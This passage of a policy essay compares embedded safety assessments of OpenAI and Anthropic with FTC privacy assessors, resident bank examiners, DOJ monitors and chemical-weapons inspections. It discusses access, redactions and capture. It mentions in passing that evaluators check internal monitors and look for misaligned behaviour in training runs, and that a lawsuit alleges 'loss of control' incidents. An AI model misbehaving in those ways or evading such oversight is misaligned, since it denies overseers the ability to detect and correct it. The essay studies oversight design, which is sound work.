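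Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a shorter assignment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work starting in early December. A fuller assessment is to follow in early 2027 if the two sides agree on the details. Transluce's staff have access to models that include at least one OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem.

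These periods fall well short of the continuous assessments that GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommended in September. Its paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also called for detailed public reports at least every quarter. It recommended that evaluators examine the permissions and security controls of internal AI agents, which is not the main task of any of the four assessors.

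A lack of staff time is less of a problem, at least for Apollo. Six people working full time for four months provide about 104 person-weeks, nearly four times what METR spent on its November assessment of Anthropic. How well Apollo can use that time depends on what OpenAI lets it see.

### Selection and pay

OpenAI chose all four organisations, and it must also approve each Transluce employee before the work starts. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to run security checks on people who will see its unreleased models. But the same power would let it turn away a known critic, and an outsider would struggle to tell why someone had been rejected.

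Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for compute and supplies devices and a workspace. Goodfire's independence is less clear. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report by The Information cited by Zvi Mowshowitz. The main audience for Goodfire's work will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weak verification because the findings go mainly to the company whose conduct is in question.

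OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", a term that normally means a wait before someone may move between an evaluating organisation and a company it has evaluated. The wait makes it harder for a company to reward a lenient evaluator with a job, but it would not stop the company from offering to buy the evaluator's whole organisation.

### Interviews and attestation

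OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Assessors approached by anyone else must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but not an employee who wants to report something without managers finding out.

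Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing". For example, an employee might reveal that managers had verbally agreed to an exception to a pause and never written it down.

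Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if it can establish the finding independently or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers let staff use a new model before its safety review was complete. Apollo would first look for the date of the review in the records it has. If those records confirm or refute the claim, Apollo can publish. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI does, it will have formally admitted the early use. If it refuses, readers will learn that it refused, but not that staff used the model early.

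The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a company should not have to see every casual remark published. In a financial audit, however, management's written statement supplements the auditor's other evidence. Apollo needs OpenAI's statement before it can use a witness account that it cannot confirm another way, so OpenAI has the most control when the evidence is purely oral.

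### Redactions, disputes and consequences

Apollo plans to publish two reports, the first on what training encourages and the second on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

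Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because the public cannot test those models itself, whereas anyone with an account can test a released one.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the matter to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce describes the committee as independent. It is separate from the managers whose work is under review, but it is not neutral, because it belongs to the organisation under inspection. Anthropic has announced no comparable arrangement for its disputes with METR. Transluce's other protection is that it will publicly report what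 access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce's announced terms do not commit OpenAI to act on a bad finding. Apollo had warned in its September principles that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carried little weight in development decisions. A court could impose consequences. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the case proceeds, the state can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which none of the four assessors can do.

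### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The pilots fall short of that promise. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR wrote in that proposal that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

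Korbak, by then a former employee, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". thezvi praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but he agrees that the pilots do not meet the pledge. He also points out that OpenAI presented the pilots in its announcement as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning the pledge.

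OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators and companies have not agreed on common terms, but they have some starting points. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum, and Anthropic had announced much broader access for METR a month earlier. Altman had also set a standard of his own. Whether an evaluator can see what an employee sees is a fairly simple question, and OpenAI could have answered it without waiting for the rest of the industry.

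A better argument for narrow access is that an assessor testing one well-defined claim does not need to see everything, and one who sees less has fewer secrets to leak. This works as long as the company grants the access needed to test that claim.

### Apollo's complaint

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the scope of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had taken the assessment to cover only part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that Apollo could not credibly judge OpenAI's systems on that basis.

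Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the assessors' access, which was only initial, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during ongoing talks. Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more.

Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell how much they disagree. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a single very large run could be a generous starting point and still be inadequate for Apollo's claim about internal use. Nightingale made a similar point in a memo, predicting that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also reports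 this concern.

METR might be able to help check one of OpenAI's pauses. It has access to a sample of checkpoints from the run that Chen described. If that is the run OpenAI says it held back until 28 August, METR may be able to see when training began. But METR's task is to look for misaligned behaviour in the run, and its published brief does not include confirming the start date.

Apollo's report has no announced date. If Apollo cannot reach a conclusion, it has the right to explain publicly which limits on its work prevented it from doing so. Transluce's six weeks on site will end around mid-January 2027.

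## Company monitors under legal settlements, and resident bank examiners

Anthropic and OpenAI let their assessors in voluntarily and can send them away. US authorities have long placed outsiders in companies that have no such choice. A company accused of breaking the law may have to accept an assessor or monitor as part of a settlement, and government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Both arrangements have had well-documented failures, and the authorities rewrote some of the rules afterwards.

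### Facebook's privacy assessments

In November 2011 Facebook agreed to settle charges from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection regulator. When the FTC (2012) made the settlement final on 10 August 2012, it alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and had then repeatedly allowed it to become public.

Under a consent order with the FTC, Facebook had to set up a privacy programme and submit it to outside checks for 20 years. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011) sets out one assessment within 180 days and another every two years, each by a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional". A member of the public wanted a fine, but the FTC (2012) replied by letter that the law let it fine Facebook only for later violations of the order, not for the original conduct. It therefore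 needed a way to detect violations, and the assessments were supposed to help.

Facebook itself hired the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to the firm's 2017 assessment (PwC, 2018). An FTC official had to approve the choice.

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. It harvested the personal data of 87 million Facebook users, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy advocacy group. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) reports that an app collected the data in 2014, and that Facebook discovered in late 2015 that the app's developer had sold it.

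PwC's assessments covered both dates, with one period ending on 11 February 2015 and the next running from 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017. Both times, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough. 9to5Mac dates the second report to 12 April 2017, more than a year after Facebook had learned of the sale. Firstpost's *Facebook's privacy practices were cleared by PwC* gives December instead, but April is more plausible because the order gave the assessor 60 days from the end of each period to report.

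### Why management's word mattered

PwC addressed its *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), which covers the two years to February 2015, to Facebook's management. The firm used "Company-specific criteria" to examine "Management's Assertion" that the privacy programme existed and worked. The 2017 opinion, as quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*, is also based on the programme "set forth in Management's Assertion".

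PwC tested Facebook's controls rather than relying entirely on the company's word, but management had described the programme that PwC tested. In 2014 Facebook still allowed apps to collect this kind of data, so an auditor who checked only whether the company followed its own rules could have found nothing wrong with it.

The sale broke Facebook's rules. PwC could have taken it into account only if Facebook had disclosed it or PwC's own tests had happened to reveal it. According to 9to5Mac, it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC or was required to.

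Outsiders had little chance of spotting the problem. Ortutay (2018) noted in *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* that the public version of the 2017 report was heavily redacted. EPIC requested the assessments under freedom-of-information law in March 2018, the month newspapers revealed the scale of the affair. The FTC had been receiving the assessments since 2013, but it too began to investigate only after the newspaper reports.

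### What the 2019 order changed

In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook and a stricter order, which a federal court approved in April 2020. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists three alleged violations of the 2012 order. Facebook allegedly misrepresented users' control over their data, misrepresented what it made accessible to third parties, and failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. PwC had given favourable opinions on that programme.

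The new rules, which the FTC (2019) summarised in its announcement, answer fairly specific failures.

| Rule in the new order | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's statements | PwC's opinion started from management's own account |
| The FTC can remove the assessor as well as approve it | A lenient assessor could keep the job for years |
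| Facebook may not mislead the assessor | The assessor may not have known about Cambridge Analytica |
| Facebook must report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days | Facebook knew about the sale long before the public did |
| The assessor reports to a privacy committee of the board every quarter | Two years could pass between assessments |
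| Only that committee can remove the compliance officers who run the programme | The chief executive could dismiss the people responsible for privacy |
| Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must separately certify compliance every quarter and every year | No named person was answerable for a false assurance |

The certifications are attestations, so for these the FTC still relies on management's word. But a false certification exposes the signer to civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC (2019). An executive who has to sign every three months has a strong reason to ask subordinates awkward questions before signing. The 30-day rule is probably more useful to an assessor, though, because it alerts the assessor to problems they did not know to look for.

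Facebook still hires and pays its assessor. But when the FTC proposed tighter restrictions in May 2023, it said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. This is some evidence that the new rules helped, although the assessing firm and the programme had also changed. Facebook's parent company, Meta, disputed the FTC's power to change the order. The FTC's case page, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), lists a decision on that power in November 2024 and a further step in January 2025.

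### The powers of a resident bank examiner

Federal banking agencies examine US banks whether or not the banks have done anything wrong. Federal law entitles the agencies to inspect a bank's books, demand records and question its staff under oath. Obstructing an examination is a crime. An agency that finds unsafe practices can order the bank to stop them, fine it or remove its managers. At the largest banks, a team of examiners works on site all year.

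A bank cannot choose its examiners. Large banks pay fees towards their supervision but have no say over an individual examiner's pay. These rules keep examiners from depending on the bank in the way a hired auditor depends on its client.

In return, the examiners keep what they learn secret. Neither they nor the bank may disclose the examiners' findings without the agency's permission. Secrecy helps prevent a run on a bank with a poor rating and encourages bankers to be frank. It also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the examiners are doing their job.

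### David Beim's review

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of 12 regional banks in the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, supervises many Wall Street firms. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why it had supervised large banks so badly. Dudley gave Beim unlimited access on the condition that the results stayed secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of an article by the news organisation ProPublica.

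Beim interviewed dozens of employees and wrote a 27-page report, which Hockett (2014) cites as a discussion draft of 10 September 2009. Several people told Beim that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and so had been less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them. One supervisor described regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in." The remark appears in a footnote, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). Officials had asked Beim to remove the phrase "regulatory capture", according to *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014), a blog post by ICBA, a trade association for small banks that has its own dispute with regulators over their treatment of large banks.

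Oversight suffered from problems inside the New York Fed as well as from friendliness between examiners and bankers. Common Dreams (2014), another reprint of ProPublica's article, describes examiners who were afraid to contradict their superiors, and managers who watered down findings through consensus and repeated vetting. Secrecy inside the New York Fed also gave gatekeepers power, which they used to protect the banks. An examiner who was independent of a bank could therefore still have a finding dropped as it moved up the hierarchy.

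### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Beim urged the New York Fed to hire experts who were willing to speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as one of a new group of specialist examiners and was assigned to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in May 2012 after she refused.

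Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in September 2014. In one case, examiners had serious doubts about a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander but questioned Goldman very gently.

The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had dismissed her only for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit because the guidance she accused Goldman of breaching was not a law or regulation. It did not decide whether she was right about her superiors. The recordings are good evidence of deference in particular meetings two years after Beim's report, but they cannot establish how common deference was across the New York Fed or why she lost her job.

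Another case suggests that resident examiners can miss problems for more ordinary reasons. In 2009 a team of Federal Reserve experts recommended a full examination of JPMorgan's chief investment office, which later lost more than $6 billion on derivatives. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by National Review, the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the New York Fed never carried out the examination.

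### Rotation and other remedies

Banking agencies commonly move lead examiners to another bank after about five years so that they do not grow too close to the people they supervise. However, a new examiner needs time to understand a complicated bank, and may not know which examinations the previous team planned but never did. Rotation also does not address the problem of managers who dilute findings, because only the examiners move.

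A federal law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave their agency. The Federal Reserve extended the rule to more of its senior staff in 2016. Like OpenAI's cool-off periods, the rule is meant to prevent jobs from being used to reward leniency.

The Federal Reserve had also moved decisions about the largest banks to a committee with members from Washington and several regional Reserve Banks. A committee that compares many banks can notice if one team of examiners is unusually lenient. In November 2014, shortly before a Senate hearing on regulatory capture, the Federal Reserve Board announced a review of whether dissenting examiners could get their views to decision-makers. The review came closest to addressing the problem Beim had found. At the hearing, Dudley defended his staff and said a supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police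 officer on the beat.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these measures worked. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still thought the Federal Reserve needed to better apply its policies on examiners' independence. *Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, published by the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, criticised Beim for treating capture as a management problem, arguing that its causes lie in regulation itself. Segarra's recordings give this objection some support because she made them after Beim gave his advice. However, the foundation's proposal to end the Federal Reserve's regulatory role leaves open who should look inside the banks instead.

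Legal powers also matter less if officials discourage their use. Recent policies have made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap those policies, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### How prosecutors choose a monitor

The US Justice Department often agrees not to prosecute a company, or to delay a prosecution, if the company reforms. In some cases it also requires the company to pay for a monitor, an outsider who checks whether the reforms happen. Prosecutors can still prosecute the company if it breaks the agreement.

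In 2007 the federal prosecutor Chris Christie arranged for a firm run by John Ashcroft, a former attorney general and his former superior, to monitor the medical-device maker Zimmer. The work was worth between $28 million and $52 million. After the arrangement drew criticism, Craig Morford, the acting deputy attorney general, issued a memorandum on monitors in March 2008. It required a committee to consider candidates and the deputy attorney general's office to approve the choice, to keep prosecutors from giving the job to friends. The monitor was to be an agent of neither the company nor the government.

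In the Justice Department's Criminal Division, the practice is for the company to propose three candidates and, if it wishes, say which it prefers. Prosecutors can reject all three, which limits the company's ability to choose a lenient monitor. Morford's memorandum barred a company from employing its monitor for at least a year after the work ended. In 2023 the Criminal Division set this period at three years or more, for much the same reason that examiners must wait before joining a bank.

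A May 2025 memorandum replaced the 2023 version and mainly addresses a different complaint, that monitors cost too much and go beyond their assigned task. Prosecutors must weigh the expected benefits of a monitor against the cost and the burden on the business. They also cap hourly fees, approve a budget and meet the company and the monitor at least twice a year. A budget protects a company from a monitor who prolongs the work for money, but too tight a budget could stop a monitor from pursuing something unexpected.

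### Anthropic's comparison with banks

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR to resident bank examiners. Anthropic reasons that a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider does, so examiners have to come in to spot risks before they harm the public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the comparison is imperfect.

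METR resembles a resident bank examiner in its physical presence and everyday contact with staff, but it lacks an examiner's authority. It cannot compel an answer, impose a fine or stay against Anthropic's wishes. Unlike examiners, it can publish its findings about a single company. METR relies on publication for much of the influence that examiners get from legal powers, so redactions limit its influence more than they would limit that of an examiner, who can report in full to an agency with the power to act.

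Capture is a risk for METR too, because its evaluators work alongside the people they assess. METR could rotate its evaluators, but it has far fewer people to draw on than a banking agency. Clubic reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also argue that METR was never fully independent, because it came out of the AI safety movement, to which Anthropic has ties. Rotation would not help with that, since the replacements would come from the same movement. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, which limits a more ordinary conflict of interest.

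Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a weaker claim to independence. Anthropic pays it directly for the first phase, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Prosecutors would probably reject a monitor with such ties. Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work, which would be closer to how banks pay for their supervision.

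A regulator could also impose an assessor on an AI company. The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. If the investigation ended in a settlement like Facebook's, the FTC could require independent testing and prompt incident reports from the start.

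## Inspecting private industry: chemical and biological weapons

Bank examiners and monitors appointed under legal settlements check companies on behalf of the companies' own government. Checking compliance with a ban on chemical or biological weapons is harder, because international inspectors have to enter private plants full of trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for such inspections, and the chemical industry supported them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no such provision, and in July 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections.

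### Declaration and routine inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the chemical inspections. Its 193 member states fund it, with shares based on their UN contributions, so companies neither choose nor pay their inspectors.

Each state must declare its relevant chemicals and plants within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for it and again every year, according to the treaty text published by the OPCW. The Convention sorts the most important chemicals into three lists, called schedules:

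- Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons such as sarin, and close relatives with hardly any peaceful use.
- Schedule 2 consists mainly of ingredients for weapons that industry also uses in modest amounts.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that now goes into plastics.

Inspectors make routine visits to declared plants without having to suspect a violation. They compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice of an inspection lasting up to 96 hours, while a Schedule 3 plant gets 120 hours' notice of an inspection that normally lasts one day. Government escorts accompany the inspectors. India's National Authority, which implements the Convention there, tells its escorts to protect the plant's confidential information and to clear up the inspectors'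 doubts.

Routine inspection cannot reveal a site that a state has left off its list. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and OPCW inspectors worked there for years. Yet in March 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than a hundred sites beyond those Syria had declared may have been involved in its weapons programme, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The OPCW (2026) reported that weapons experts from the fallen Assad government had told inspectors about undeclared items at one location.

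### Challenge inspection

To deal with hidden sites, the Convention allows a state that suspects a violation to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection". According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the inspection can take place at any facility on another member's territory, declared or not. The accusing state names the site, the rule it thinks the other state has broken and the grounds for its suspicion. The OPCW's Director-General then chooses the inspectors, who may not be citizens of either state.

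The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop an inspection request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. This requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The inspection otherwise goes ahead, so the accused state's allies cannot block it by abstaining.

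The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the timetable for an undeclared site.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country | The OPCW tells the inspected state which site they will visit |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The state accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one |
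| 36 hours after arrival | The state brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 hours after arrival | The inspectors gain access to the site |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

A state that uses every hour allowed can therefore keep inspectors out for five days (12 + 108 hours) from when it receives the minimum notice. A plant that was breaking the rules would use that time to remove evidence. To make this harder, inspectors may monitor the exits and sample air, soil and waste water as soon as they reach the boundary. They may also inspect departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars.

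The accusing state may send an observer to follow the inspection and make recommendations to the inspectors. The inspectors decide how much weight to give those recommendations, and the observer may enter only where the inspected state allows.

States can refuse particular inspectors, but only in advance. The OPCW circulates a list of names, and each state has 30 days to reject any of them. A later objection takes effect only after another 30 days. Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. If a state rejects so many inspectors that the OPCW cannot do its work, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council. OpenAI likewise approves each Transluce employee in advance, but no neutral body reviews its refusals.

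### Managed access at an invented plant

Managed access lets the inspected party shield secrets if it answers the inspectors' question another way. For example, a state might suspect a pesticide plant in another state of making a nerve-agent ingredient in its largest reactor. The plant's owner may have no such ingredient to hide but want to protect a secret catalyst and the reactor's operating temperatures.

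At the briefing before the inspection, the plant's manager identifies the control room and the catalyst store as sensitive. Staff may then remove papers, log off computers, and cover the displays and catalyst containers. The inspectors still need to know what the reactor has made, so they take a wipe sample from inside it. The plant can insist that the analysis show only whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present, which lets the inspectors check the accusation without learning the plant's manufacturing process.

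The state must make "every reasonable effort" to show that the covered containers are unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let one inspector look in from the doorway. If it offers nothing, the inspectors cannot force access, but their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, so the Executive Council can see how far a refusal weakened the findings.

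A plant with many similar rooms can let inspectors open a random selection of them. Suppose it has 20 locked storerooms and the inspectors pick five. If only one room holds banned material, they have a 25% chance of opening it. If four rooms do, the chance of opening at least one of them rises to about 72%. This method protects most of the plant's secrets and is more likely to detect a large violation than a small one.

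The restricted chemical test cannot detect a weapon that is missing from the schedules. In 2018, attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, before states had added such agents to Schedule 1.

### Who controls the report

The Convention's annex on confidentiality has the same legal force as its articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The OPCW may request only the information it needs, and its staff must sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it.

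The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of a challenge inspection. It can ask the OPCW to withhold confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the OPCW decides. When outside bodies inspect Anthropic, Anthropic makes that decision. However, the OPCW has less to redact because its reports go to governments rather than the public. Inspected companies also bear some risk, because the Convention exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff.

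### Why chemical companies supported inspection

From the late 1980s, governments tested draft inspection rules at working chemical plants. The trials let companies find out what inspectors needed to see and what a plant could keep hidden without obstructing them. According to Rosenberg's article *Allergic Reaction*, which also defends inspections for biology, the chemical industry helped develop the Chemical Weapons Convention's protections for confidential information.

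Companies had several reasons to help. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and they could expect more workable rules if they took part in writing them. American exporters also stood to lose customers if the Senate refused to ratify the Convention, which banned trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members from 2000. During the ratification debate, the main US industry association estimated that about $600 million a year in exports was at risk.

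The Senate ratified the Convention in April 1997, but the law Congress passed in 1998 to implement it limits inspections. The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. Samples may not leave the country for analysis. If a plant's owner does not consent, officials need a search warrant.

The warrant is compatible with the Convention, which allows for constitutional limits on searches. The president's power to refuse an inspection is harder to justify, since a member state cannot refuse a challenge inspection (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The condition on samples keeps the analysis on the inspected state's territory, where other states have less reason to trust the result. Any other member could demand the same exceptions.

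### A power that no state has used

Gade, a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls the challenge inspection the most significant part of the Convention (Gade, 2013). But the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state had requested one. States had instead asked for improvised missions in countries including Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

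Accusing another government carries political risks, and the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found no violation. Governments can also take less drastic steps. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom formally asked Russia for clarification under the Convention. Russia replied eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

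The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter violations, but nobody can measure how much because none has taken place. The timetable is also untested against an unwilling state. By May 2025, 51 states had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies for the team.

The OPCW also limits inspectors to seven years in the job. This reduces expertise, as rotating bank examiners does, and in November 2024 member states allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors.

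The OPCW's members can punish a violator by suspending its rights in the organisation, as they did with Syria in 2021 after it used chemical weapons. They restored those rights on 9 July 2026, under Syria's new government, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

### The draft protocol for biological weapons

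The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly built up a large weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues note that the world learned of it from defectors because the treaty had no inspectors. In 1995 member states began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement meant to strengthen compliance. The chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text in March 2001.

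Under the system Rosenberg describes, states would declare the installations most useful to someone trying to make biological weapons. Inspectors would visit a random selection of these, and could make further visits to clear up doubts about the declarations or about sites left out of them. As a last resort, a state could demand a challenge investigation.

The visits were less intrusive than chemical weapons inspections. Inspectors could take samples only during a challenge investigation, and the host country controlled their access. Countries did not have to declare most drug plants.

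*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that more than 50 of about 55 negotiating states supported the text as the basis for an agreement. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government would not accept the text even with changes, and the talks ended without a protocol.

### The American reasons and the replies

*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argued that the inspection model for chemical weapons does not work for biological ones. Ingredients for chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, which inspectors can recognise by the equipment needed to handle toxic and corrosive materials, whereas almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant American sites in the thousands or even tens of thousands, and said it changed often.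 Inspectors would therefore visit a random sample of an almost random list, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.

Defenders replied that the protocol was never meant to catch every violation. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought a commercial plant would be the ideal place for a country to hide a weapons programme. If the plant had to be declared and could be visited, the country would probably move the work to a secret site, at greater cost and risk. This is a good argument that the protocol would have had some deterrent effect, but it does not show that inspectors could have found the secret site.

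A few months later, John Bolton, a senior State Department official, said the protocol would have given violators a "safe harbor". Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, answered that violators would probably not join, because membership would increase their risk of exposure. Their answer supports part of Bolton's case, since inspectors cannot visit a state that does not join.

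Mahley also argued that visits endangered trade secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal why it is efficient. A company would have to cover up a great deal, which might itself look suspicious, and a competitor or hostile state could exploit the suspicion. Yet in September 2000 Mahley had told Congress that chemical inspections had shown confidential information could be adequately protected, and that the effect on American facilities "should be manageable". The United States had not submitted any trial visits, but other countries had reported 12 and concluded from each that inspectors could do useful work without exposing secrets.

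American biotechnology companies were especially worried about their proprietary strains of microbes. Rosenberg writes that the draft protocol met their main wishes on sampling and access, and that by mid-2001 their trade associations were avoiding a public position on it. European companies had worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol. She accuses American officials of encouraging industry's complaints to hide their own concerns.

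Biodefence may have been one such concern. Mahley said the United States had the largest declared programme of biodefence research and so had the most to lose. In September 2001 a newspaper revealed that the government had secretly set out to develop a modified anthrax strain to test its vaccine, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. This shows that the government had secrets to protect, but not that those secrets determined its decision. Rosenberg herself blames the new administration's hostility to arms-control treaties.

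American negotiators had also helped create some of the weaknesses they criticised, by insisting on exceptions for biodefence sites and on the ban on sampling during visits. China, Iran, Pakistan, Cuba and Libya were obstacles too, because they had significant objections to the text.

### What separated the two cases, and where AI falls

Chemical and biological inspections differed most in what inspectors could hope to detect. Chemical inspectors had a manageable list of plants and could test for listed substances, while biological inspectors faced thousands of changing sites. Large pre-training runs are closer to the chemical case because few sites can house enough chips for them. Smaller post-training runs and internal use of a finished model can use far fewer chips, which makes them closer to the biological case.

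Legal and illegal work also look more alike in biology than in chemistry. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and the only difference may be the intended use. Much AI work has this problem, as when a job labelled "evaluation" is really training. It can help to write a rule as a ban on training runs above a stated amount of compute, which resembles a limit on a listed chemical. A ban on "dangerous research" requires inspectors to judge the purpose of the work.

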